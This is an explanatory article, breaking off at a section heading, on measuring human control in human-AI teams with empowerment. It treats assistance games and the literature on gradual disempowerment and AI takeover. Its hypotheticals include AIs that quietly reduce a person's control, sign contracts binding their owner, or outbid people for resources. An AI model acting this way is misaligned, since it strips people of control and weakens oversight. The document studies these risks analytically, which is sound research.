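# Who holds control in a human-AI team: measuring it with empowerment

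## How empowerment measures control

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent here is anything that acts, such as an animal, a robot, a person or a computer program. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *Empowerment*. They observed that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee of high rank and a person with money in the bank are all well off in that each has many options. They wanted a single quantity for this that would apply to any agent, so that nobody would have to define success anew for every creature and task.

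In the past few years, researchers have applied empowerment to people who work with AI systems. Some train assistants to increase a person's empowerment. Researchers can also compute empowerment for either member of a human-AI pair to examine who holds control. Both uses depend on details of the definition, particularly on what the other member of the pair is doing meanwhile.

### Four doors

Researchers in the field describe any such situation with states, actions and policies. A state is the situation at one moment. An action is something an agent can do in a state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, if a person is in a hall with four doors, the state is "in the hall", the actions are trying door 1, 2, 3 or 4, and one possible policy is to try each door with probability one quarter.

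Suppose every door opens onto a different room and the person follows that policy. Somebody who later finds them in room 3 knows which door they took. Beforehand there were four equally likely answers, which takes two yes-or-no questions to settle, and afterwards there is nothing left to ask. The room has told the observer 2 bits about the door. This quantity is the mutual information between door and room: how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells you about another. With $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the state that follows,

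$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

$H(S')$ is the entropy of the later state, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits ($\log_2 k$ for $k$ equally likely possibilities). $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Subtracting it removes the variation that the action does not explain. For example, if a trapdoor dropped the person into a random room whichever door they tried, the room would vary as much as before, but knowing the door would not help predict it. Both terms would equal 2 bits, so the difference would be zero.

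Mutual information depends on how the person chooses. Someone who always takes door 1 produces 0 bits, even in a hall where everything works, because their choice never varies. To measure the hall rather than the person's habits, information theorists use channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve. The "channel" is the list of probabilities with which each action (the input) leads to each outcome (the output). These terms come from telephone and radio engineering, where the input is the signal sent and the output is the signal received.

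Four working doors have a capacity of 2 bits. If doors 3 and 4 lead to the same room, a person who picks evenly among the doors ends up in that room half the time, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If they instead reach each of the three rooms with probability one third, splitting the shared room's third between doors 3 and 4, the mutual information rises to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum. If all four doors are locked, every action leaves the person in the hall and the capacity is 0. A companion paper by Klyubin and his co-authors, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, makes the same point with a starker example: an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control.

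### The definition and its horizon

Empowerment is this capacity, applied to an agent's actions over some stretch of time. In the formula of Klyubin and colleagues,

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}),$$

where $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the reading of the agent's own sensor $n$ steps later, and the maximum runs over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

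An agent's measured empowerment depends on what its sensor can detect. In one of the grid-world examples in the companion paper, an agent stands near a box that it can push. Its empowerment over five steps reaches as much as 7.79 bits if it can perceive where the box is, but stays at 5.93 bits if it cannot, although the box moves in both cases. Work on AI assistants usually measures a person's influence on the state of the world instead of on a sensor reading, so the person's figure can include effects that they never notice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a "sensor" that picks out only the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control.

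In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment can be computed by counting, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. The action determines the result, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero, leaving only $H(S')$. This entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Empowerment is therefore $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach, so two doors to one room count once. When actions have uncertain results, counting no longer works, and researchers find the maximum with a standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action equal probability, then repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

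The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. On an open grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 5$ (2.32 bits) for one step, $\log_2 13$ (3.70 bits) for two and $\log_2 61$ (5.93 bits) for five, since many of the 3,125 different sequences of five actions end in the same cell. A longer horizon can also change which of two positions has more empowerment. A hall with four doors onto closets has more than a hall with two doors onto long corridors at a horizon of one step, but less once the horizon is long enough to include the corridors' own doors. The theory doesn't determine the right horizon. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), one of the first papers to build an assistant around a person's empowerment, treats it as a setting that the designer picks.

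The original definition also has the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance, and it counts only where the agent ends up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a version that lets the person observe and react at every step and counts the entire path. Empowerment under this version is never smaller than under the original. The new version also seems more natural for people, since they react to what they see as they act. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to have a small effect in most scenarios.

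Nowhere does the formula refer to what the agent wants. A treasury and a broom cupboard are one outcome each.

### What a person could do, and what they do

Empowerment is a maximum over ways of choosing actions, so it describes a situation and doesn't predict behaviour. For Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the best way of choosing is only a device for scoring the state, and no one has to act that way.

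*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) works with a second quantity, effective empowerment: the mutual information between the human's actions and later states under the policies that the human and the AI actually follow. In full, the paper adds it up over time,

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and of the AI (the "robot"), $a_t^H$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a randomly drawn number of steps later. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight and also sets how far ahead $s^+$ tends to lie.

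Suppose all four doors in the hall work, and the person takes door 1 nine times in ten and splits the remaining tenth equally among the others. Looking one step ahead, their empowerment is 2 bits, but their effective empowerment is about 0.63 bits. If they always take door 1, their effective empowerment is 0. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls one-step effective empowerment "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it can never exceed empowerment.

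The effective version is more practical because it needs only a record of what people and machines did, whereas finding the maximum requires knowing what would happen under behaviour that nobody may ever have tried. However, it does not distinguish a person who has no choice from one who always chooses the same thing. An employee who walks through door 1 to their office every morning scores zero, the same as a prisoner. Low effective empowerment alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody has lost control.

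### The AI is part of the channel

Human empowerment is the empowerment of the human's actions while the AI acts by its given policy. That last clause does a lot of work. What happens after the person tries a door may depend on what the AI does at the same moment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle this by averaging over the AI's action:

$$p_{\pi_R}(s' \mid s, a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R).$$

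$P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$ is the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the human does $a_H$ and the AI does $a_R$. If we weight it by the probability that the AI does $a_R$ and sum over the AI's possible actions, we get a channel from the human's action alone to the next state. Human empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Changing the AI's policy changes the channel, even if the building and the person stay the same.

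To see how much this can change, suppose an AI runs the building. It can lock doors, and it can turn a carousel that holds the four rooms, so that each door opens onto the next room along. The person cannot see the carousel.

| What the AI does | Human empowerment, one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 2 bits |
| Locks one door | 2 bits |
| Locks two doors | $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits |
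| Locks three doors | 1 bit |
| Locks all four doors | 0 bits |
| Turns the carousel by one room, always | 2 bits |
| Tosses a coin each time to decide whether to turn it by one room | 1 bit |
| Picks one of the carousel's four positions at random each time | 0 bits |

Locking a single door does not lower the person's empowerment, because trying the locked door leaves them in the hall, which counts as a fourth distinct outcome. The measure counts the hall the same as the room behind the door, though most people would prefer the room.

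By tossing a coin to set the carousel, the AI halves the person's control without locking any doors. With the carousel fixed in either position, the person would have the full 2 bits. But with the coin toss, door 1 leads to room 1 or room 2 and door 3 leads to room 3 or room 4, so the person can reliably choose only between the two pairs of rooms, which is 1 bit. If the AI turned the carousel first and put up a sign showing its position, that position would become part of the state the person acts in, and they would have 2 bits again. An assistant can therefore raise a person's empowerment just by behaving in ways they can anticipate.

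Over longer horizons, empowerment also depends on how the AI reacts. Suppose the AI doesn't interfere while the person is in the hall, but escorts them straight back whenever they enter a room. After two steps they are always in the hall, so the original definition, which counts only the endpoint, gives 0 bits. The version that counts the whole path gives 2 bits, because the person chose which room to visit. Which number better describes their control depends on whether a short visit was useful to them.

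### Reward inference and assistance games

Most research on helpful machines has instead focused on the person's goals. In reward inference, a machine uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want, then acts to bring it about. The classic technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, higher for better) under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so.

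Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in the simple version of learning a reward by watching a person. The first is that a robot that learned a person's taste for coffee and adopted it would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is more fundamental. The technique assumes the person is an expert doing the task as usual, but an expert who makes coffee quickly while a robot watches is a poor teacher. They might teach better by slowing down, explaining the steps and showing where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, while the AI starts with a probability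 for each possible reward. Both players then have a reason for the human to teach and the AI to learn, so nobody has to program in those behaviors.

Several papers question whether an observer can infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so nobody can recover the exact one. They also studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying one film genre after another. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice vanishes over time, the observer can learn which choice is best but has no guarantee of learning how much the person values the others. Stronger assumptions about how the person learns provide that guarantee. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes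 the inference as highly brittle when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite work arguing that human goals change and cannot be identified from behaviour.

Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals wrongly guesses B and leaves C shut. A robot that looks at the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. It never needs to know where the person is heading, which is why empowerment appeals to researchers who train assistants on it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

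However, the case against reward inference has weakened since 2020. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than $10^{400}$, in which an AI that can't see the plan for a house helps a Minecraft player build it. Real players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory with efficient methods by which a human and an assistant can learn to play well over repeated rounds.

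The Minecraft result did require a good model of the players. Models that assumed people pursue reward near-optimally predicted real players badly, so the team had to combine recordings of human play with a search algorithm. The team also had a collection of houses from which to draw goals. Empowerment looks most useful when nobody can list what a person might want or predict how they would try to get it.

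Measuring empowerment still requires someone to decide which differences between states count, which actions belong to the person and how far ahead to look, and to know or estimate how the AI will behave. Heitzig and Potham also want to avoid guessing people's actual goals, but they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals of any kind, and that it ignores the limits of human rationality. For example, a person who cannot work out which door leads where would still score the full 2 bits.

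## How a team can gain control while the human's share falls

Human empowerment measures how much a person can affect while the AI follows its policy. We also need to measure the pair's empowerment to find the person's share of the pair's control.

### The pair as one agent

Joint empowerment is the channel capacity from everyone's actions, taken together as one input, to the state that follows. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, write it as

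$$\mathcal{E}^J(s_t) = \max_{\boldsymbol{\omega}} I(\mathbf{a}_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the combination of actions that the members take at time $t$, and $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is a rule by which the group could choose that combination. If a person can do 4 things and an AI can do 32, the input is one of 128 combinations. Adding up the members' own empowerments gives a different quantity, although some papers call that joint empowerment too.

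Van der Heiden and her co-authors trained teams of simulated agents, not people. Such agents tend to learn their partners' habits and then fail when a partner changes. To make the agents more responsive, the researchers wanted to reward each one for adjusting its next action to what the others had just done. Because the number of pairs of agents grows with the square of the team's size, they proposed joint empowerment as a substitute that takes less computation. In a task where simulated particles had to spread out over landmarks, agents with an empowerment bonus earned more reward on average than agents without one.

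They also describe joint empowerment as the group's collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism". The mathematics supports this reading. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) had already studied the same quantity, which they called "joint capacity", and shown that two agents in a shared environment reduce to the same model as one agent with two actuators (the parts it acts with, such as hands). Joint empowerment therefore treats the human and the AI as parts of one agent and takes no account of which of them does the work.

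Joint empowerment also assumes that the members can coordinate their actions. Capdepuy and his co-authors distinguish joint capacity from "total capacity", where each member chooses independently. For example, suppose two members each put either one coin or no coin in a box, and the outcome is the number of coins. If they choose independently, they can reach at most 1.5 bits. If they coordinate so that the totals 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, they reach $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. Joint empowerment is the higher figure, and a person and an AI that never communicate may fall short of it.

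Dividing human empowerment by joint empowerment gives the human share. This is a working definition, not a standard measure.

### A ceiling but no floor

The human share can never exceed 100%. Let the human choose actions $A_H$ in any way at all, let the AI choose $A_R$ by its policy, and let $S'$ be the state that follows. Then

$$I(A_H;S') \le I(A_H;S') + I(A_R;S' \mid A_H) = I(A_H,A_R;S')$$

$$I(A_H,A_R;S') \le \max_{p(a_H,a_R)} I(A_H,A_R;S') = \mathcal{E}^J.$$

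The first line holds because mutual information is never negative, so someone who learns both the human's action and the AI's knows at least as much about the outcome as someone who learns only the human's. The second holds because the maximum includes the way the two members choose here. Both lines hold however the human chooses, so they hold for the way of choosing that gives human empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues state the bound without proving it.

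Over several steps, the bound requires us to compute both figures under the same rules about whether members can react. In the building with four doors and a carousel of rooms, suppose that after the person picks a door, a draught spins the carousel to a random position. The AI sees where it stopped and turns it back before the door opens, so the person has 2 bits. But if we compute joint empowerment as though both members fix all their actions in advance, the AI cannot correct for the draught and the pair has 0 bits. The contradiction disappears if we also let members react and count the whole path when computing the joint figure, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do for the human alone.

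There is no corresponding lower limit. Suppose the AI can again lock the doors and turn the carousel, and we count only where the person ends up. Together they can produce five outcomes, the four rooms and the hall, so joint empowerment is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits. The AI's policy doesn't change this value, because joint empowerment is maximized over the AI's choices as well as the person's. Human empowerment does depend on the policy, so the person's share is 86% if the AI leaves everything alone, 43% if it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the carousel by one room, and zero if it picks the carousel's position at random.

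Capdepuy and colleagues describe a physical situation where the same thing happens. Two agents stand side by side on a line of tiles. Each can step left, step right or stay, and they can't share a tile. Together they can reach six arrangements, so joint empowerment is $\log_2 6$, about 2.58 bits. If the left agent is a person and the right one is a robot, the person's share depends on how the robot behaves, even though the robot's abilities stay the same. If the robot always stands still, the person can only stay or step left, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment and a 39% share. If the robot always steps out of the way, the person can also step right, and their share rises to 61%.

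An AI can reduce the human's share of control just by how it behaves. The share also falls when the AI gains new abilities, even if the person loses none.

### Separate choices

A café owner picks one of four main dishes each day, and an AI prints the menu without making any choices. There are four possible menus, so joint empowerment and human empowerment are both 2 bits, and the owner's share is 100%.

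The owner then lets the AI choose the starter, side dish and dessert, which it can combine in 32 ways. The AI also finds new suppliers, so the owner can now pick from eight main dishes. That makes $8 \times 32 = 256$ possible menus, so joint empowerment is $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits. The menu shows which main dish the owner picked, whatever the AI chooses, so human empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and the human's share is $3/8$.

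The owner would be worse off if the AI signed a supply contract that left only two main dishes. There would then be 64 possible menus, or 6 bits, and the owner would control 1 of those bits.

| Situation | Owner's options | AI's options | Joint empowerment | Human empowerment | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no choice | 4 | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| AI chooses, owner has more dishes | 8 | 32 | 8 bits | 3 bits | 37.5% |
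| AI chooses, owner has the same dishes | 4 | 32 | 7 bits | 2 bits | 29% |
| AI chooses, owner has fewer dishes | 2 | 32 | 6 bits | 1 bit | 17% |

Each time the AI gains a choice, joint empowerment rises and the human's share falls. But only the owner with fewer dishes has lost control in absolute terms. The owner with eight dishes has twice as many options as before, though a much smaller share of what the pair can do.

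An assistant trained to maximize joint empowerment would sign the restrictive contract rather than leave the café as it was, because joint empowerment is 6 bits with the contract and 2 without it. Van der Heiden's agents shared a single reward and none of them represented a person, so it didn't matter which of them held control.

A weakness of the share is that it depends heavily on which outcomes we count. Suppose the AI also picks one of 1,024 combinations of typeface and paper for the menu. That adds 10 bits to joint empowerment. The owner with eight main dishes now has 3 bits out of 18, or 17%, the same share as the owner who had to give up half their dishes. If we decide that typeface and paper don't matter, the share returns to 37.5%.

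The share compares logarithms, so it also changes slowly as the number of options grows. An owner with eight main dishes has 3 bits, so the AI would need 27 bits, or about 134 million options, to bring the owner's share down to 10%.

Capdepuy and his co-authors call this kind of arrangement "non-interfering". Each member affects a separate part of the outcome, so neither can get in the other's way and coordination adds nothing. In the café with eight main dishes, the owner's 3 bits and the AI's 5 bits add up to the team's 8 bits. The members' bits no longer add up to the team's total when both try to decide the same thing.

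### One decision between two

Suppose a café owner used to decide alone whether the café stays open late, which gave them 1 bit of empowerment. Now the owner and the AI each vote, and a fair coin determines whose vote takes effect.

Joint empowerment is still 1 bit, because the two members can guarantee either outcome by voting the same way, and two outcomes can't carry more than 1 bit. Human empowerment depends on how the AI votes.

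First suppose the AI votes at random. If the owner votes to stay open, their vote takes effect half the time. In the other half, the AI's vote takes effect, and it agrees with the owner half of the time. The café therefore stays open with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. The same reasoning applies if the owner votes to close. By symmetry, the owner does best, for the purpose of the maximum, by voting each way equally often. The uncertainty about the outcome is then 1 bit, and after learning the owner's vote it is

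$$-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}.$$

Human empowerment is the difference, about 0.19 bits.

Now suppose the AI always votes to stay open. If the owner votes to stay open too, the café certainly does. If the owner votes to close, it closes half the time. Let $q$ be the probability that the owner votes to close, and let $h(x)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $x$. The café closes with probability $q/2$, so the uncertainty about the outcome is $h(q/2)$. Knowing the owner's vote leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when they vote to close and none otherwise, which averages $q$ bits. Then

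$$I(A_H;S') = h(q/2) - q.$$

This is largest at $q = 2/5$, where it equals $h(0.2) - 0.4 \approx 0.722 - 0.4$, or about 0.32 bits.

The owner's share has dropped from 100% to either 19% or 32%, though the pair can do just as much as before. Someone tracking only joint empowerment would not notice the drop. Unlike the owner with eight main dishes, this owner has clearly lost something, because they can no longer count on getting either result when they want it.

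The stubborn AI leaves the owner with more control than the random one, even though an owner who is equally likely to want either result gets it 75% of the time with both. With the random AI, the chance is 75% whatever they want, while with the stubborn AI it is 100% if they want to stay open and 50% if they want to close. That difference in reliability accounts for the extra bits. An owner who wants to close has a better chance with the random AI, despite having lower measured empowerment with it.

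The right to decide half the time does not determine the AI's effect on the owner either. If the AI hears the owner's vote first and always votes the same way, human empowerment is back at 1 bit. If it always votes the opposite way, the coin decides the outcome every evening and human empowerment is 0.

The owner's empowerment also depends on how often the AI's vote takes effect, but not in proportion. If the AI votes at random, the owner has 0.71 bits when the AI decides one time in ten, and less than 0.01 bits when it decides nine times in ten.

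Capdepuy and colleagues analysed this same system as an abstract channel. When the two members vote independently, their votes together carry at most 0.5 bits about the outcome, and coordination doubles that limit. In a numerical search over small two-member systems, they found none where coordination more than doubled it. Half of the pair's control in this system therefore exists only if the members act together, and it isn't obvious which member that half belongs to. The human share counts only what the owner can do given the AI's policy, and other ways of dividing joint empowerment would give different answers.

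### What researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured both joint and human empowerment in a team of people and AI systems. The café figures follow from the definitions. They show that a pair can gain control while the person loses it, but not how often real assistants cause this.

Several lines of research come close. Du and colleagues describe earlier work on computer games in which an artificial companion acts on a combination of the player's empowerment, its own, and its influence over the player. This combination differs from joint empowerment, which treats both members' actions as one input. Van der Heiden and colleagues computed a learned estimate of joint empowerment, but only for simulated agents, and focused on the rewards the agents earned as a team.

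*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* instead measures each agent's empowerment, treating the others' actions as interference, but doesn't measure the group's. In one experiment, an elastic tendon links two simulated pendulums, and each agent applies a twisting force to its own pendulum. When both agents try to increase their own empowerment and one is much stronger, the strong one tends to hold itself upright and restrain the weak one through the tendon. Agents of similar strength can both get upright, though each usually has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. The researchers then had one agent maximise its partner's empowerment. The partner got upright in conditions where it could not have done so alone, and a stronger helper made this possible in a wider range of conditions. A more powerful partner can evidently raise or lower an agent's control,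 depending on what the partner is trying to do. But without a measure of the pair's joint empowerment, we can't tell how each agent's share changed.

Most research on human-AI teams measures performance. Its central idea, complementarity, compares the team's errors with those of the human and the AI, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains. Error rates don't measure whose choices affected the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is closer to the subject of control because it looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. But it defines the kind it measures by outcomes instead of capacities, so a person can count as disempowered without losing any ability to act.

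### The case for absolute control

The human's own empowerment and the human's share can move in opposite directions, so someone has to decide which to protect. One view is that only the person's own control matters. The owner who has gone from four main dishes to eight is then better off, and the AI's 5 bits are no concern.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this position. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Most discussion of losing control to AI asks whether people can constrain the AI itself. Chin and colleagues think this misses what people care about, such as a dependable supply of food, and would rather ask what humans can no longer do than what AI systems can. They also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts have to deal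 with floods of AI-generated fake evidence. The AI that votes at random is another example, because the owner loses four fifths of a bit even though the AI isn't pursuing anything.

Their definition is broader than empowerment because it includes the ability to decide what one wants. They also insist that control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. For example, a café owner who lets an AI choose desserts has given up low-level control, perhaps to spend more time on the decisions that determine whether the café survives.

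Other researchers build the absolute view into their mathematics. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) subtracts what a person can be expected to attain with an AI adviser from what they could have attained without one. The baseline does not include the AI's own power. For the café, the baseline would be the 2 bits the owner had at the start, so an owner with 3 bits would count as having gained. Heitzig and Potham likewise build an AI's objective from people's own power, aggregated across individuals.

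In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When someone gains illegitimate power over another person, that person loses power, but someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while the patients can do more as well. Bales concludes that the simple argument from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose it" confuses the two kinds of power. The argument needs an extra step, which might be that AI systems take resources that people need, or that they use their new abilities to control people.

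In the example of the menu with eight main dishes, both sides gain power-to, whereas the vote on closing time is a contest over a single thing.

### The case for the share

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known source of the opposite worry. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If that fraction fell towards zero while the economy boomed, people might live well on investments or state payments and still have little say in what the economy produces. As a cultural parallel, the paper cites Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who are marginal within modern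 states.

Kulveit and his co-authors care about relative losses mainly because they can turn into absolute ones. AI systems with most of the money could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities might become unaffordable even as total output grew. Influence also carries over from one area to another. Companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion, and then use those to gain more economic power. Governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a government funded by AI profits might behave the same way. A strong starting position doesn't guarantee lasting power either. The paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite all it owned.

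The café owner stands to lose control only if the AI can use its control of one thing to get control of another. Choosing desserts gives the AI no control over the main dishes, but negotiating with suppliers gives it some, which could leave the owner with two dishes instead of four. A falling share is a useful warning if real economies and governments resemble the supply contract more than the dessert list. The historical examples persuade me that they often do, but they don't show how far the process would go.

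Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that even a self-interested superintelligent AI would, under fairly weak conditions, refrain from taking everything from people. If people can move between rival AI systems, competition limits how much any of them can take. If a single AI rules and people cannot leave, it has a stake in their output and does better by keeping them productive. If the AI has no long-term stake, people can withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade instead of steal.

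All of these reasons depend on people producing something the AI wants. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to replace human labour in nearly every role, and if they are right, the incentives in Thompson's model weaken. Bales argues that an AI capable enough to need nothing from people would have little reason to control them, but might still take the resources they live on if its goals had no natural limit.

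The human's share could also shrink without anyone taking control away from them. Some writers on AI assume that a group of people could copy any strategy an AI with similar resources could use to gain influence, so each side would keep roughly its starting share. Joe Carlsmith doubts that this would hold in the long run, even if people had solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what they intend. People who care about things like beauty or preventing suffering may lose influence to competitors who put all their resources into growth.

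People might also care about the share for its own sake. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody's daily life gets worse, but humans have no say in most of what happens. He calls this disenfranchisement, and leaves somewhat open whether it counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad. He suggests it might even be fair if the AI systems had moral status and far outnumbered people, though that would not make it a good idea to create them.

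Neither figure measures every loss that Bales describes. If an AI could lock all four doors but never does, the person in the hall has 2 bits and a share of 86%. Bales discusses one philosophical account on which having that kind of unaccountable power over someone is domination, even if it is never used.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a condition relevant to both views: surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Empowerment can reflect this if the horizon is long enough. Over a one-day horizon, the café owner with eight main dishes has 3 of the pair's 8 bits. But suppose the owner can dismiss the AI at the end of the month, the AI would accept this, and the owner could then choose the whole menu alone. Over a two-month horizon, the owner can reach all 256 menus, and their share of control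 over the menu is 100%. If the AI has signed contracts that outlast its dismissal, the owner's share stays low however long the horizon is.

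## Assistants trained to widen what the human can reach

Training an assistant on a person's empowerment requires an estimate of that empowerment at every step, so we can't calculate it by hand as we did for the café. Du and colleagues found a practical way to produce these estimates and called their method Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). Earlier papers had proposed that machines keep people's empowerment high, but as far as the team knew, theirs was the first assistant based on this idea to help real users. Later researchers have built on AvE and used it as a baseline.

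AvE relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. The reward has two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the human's. The first part, the ordinary task reward, covers things that matter whatever the human wants, such as avoiding collisions. The second part is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that the designer chooses.

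Du and colleagues illustrate the aim with a person in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Either would get the person through, but only clearing a path leaves them in charge of where they go.

### From counting places to measuring spread

Counting the outcomes within reach measures empowerment exactly in a small, predictable world, but the number of action sequences to check grows exponentially with their length. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore sampled sequences at random and counted the different end states they reached.

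This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the sampled sequences end only in reachable states and may miss some of them. If a fraction $p(s)$ of all sequences end in state $s$, then at least one of $m$ random sequences reaches it with probability $1-(1-p(s))^m$. In one of the paper's test cases, 91% of sequences lead to a single state and 1% lead to each of nine others. A hundred samples reach about 6.7 of the ten states on average, which gives an estimate of roughly 2.7 bits, compared with a true value of 3.3.

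Du and colleagues used this count for an experiment on a grid, but it doesn't work for a spacecraft that can be anywhere on the screen. Ten random flights almost always end in ten different places, even if those places are very close together, so nearly every state gets the same score.

Du and colleagues replaced the count with a stand-in that takes less computation. From the current state, they simulate random actions for a fixed number of steps, repeat this several times, and calculate the variance of the end states. This variance takes the place of empowerment in the reward. As a check, they compared it with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top.

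### When spread misleads

A standard identity splits the variance of the end state $S'$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S'\mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S'\mid A)\big].$$

The first part is the spread that the choice of actions $A$ explains, and the second is noise, the spread that remains once we know the actions. Empowerment excludes noise, while the stand-in counts it as control. If the noise is equal in every state, it adds the same amount to every score, so the assistant still ranks the states correctly. Du and colleagues therefore assume that noise is uniform and small compared with the effect of the actions.

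A peer reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if a wheelchair used this stand-in to "empower" the person sitting in it. Jaywalking would score higher than using a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking has many possible endings, while using the crossing almost always ends on the far side of the road.

An AI can also be the source of the noise. In the building with the carousel, if an AI picks the carousel's position at random, the person has 0 bits of empowerment. Over many tries the person still ends up in all four rooms, as many as if they were choosing, so counting end states fails here too. Salge and colleagues offer their count only for deterministic worlds.

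Another problem with variance, unrelated to noise, is that it measures distance instead of the number of options. Suppose one person can reach only two spots, 10 metres to the left and 10 metres to the right, while another can reach 21 spots spaced one metre apart over the same range. If each person reaches their spots equally often, the first has a variance of 100 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while the second has a variance of about 37 and an empowerment of 4.4 bits. An assistant trained to maximize variance would put the person in the first situation.

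Even an exact calculation of empowerment would not identify which options are worth having. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can favour influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have.

### Moving blocks out of the way

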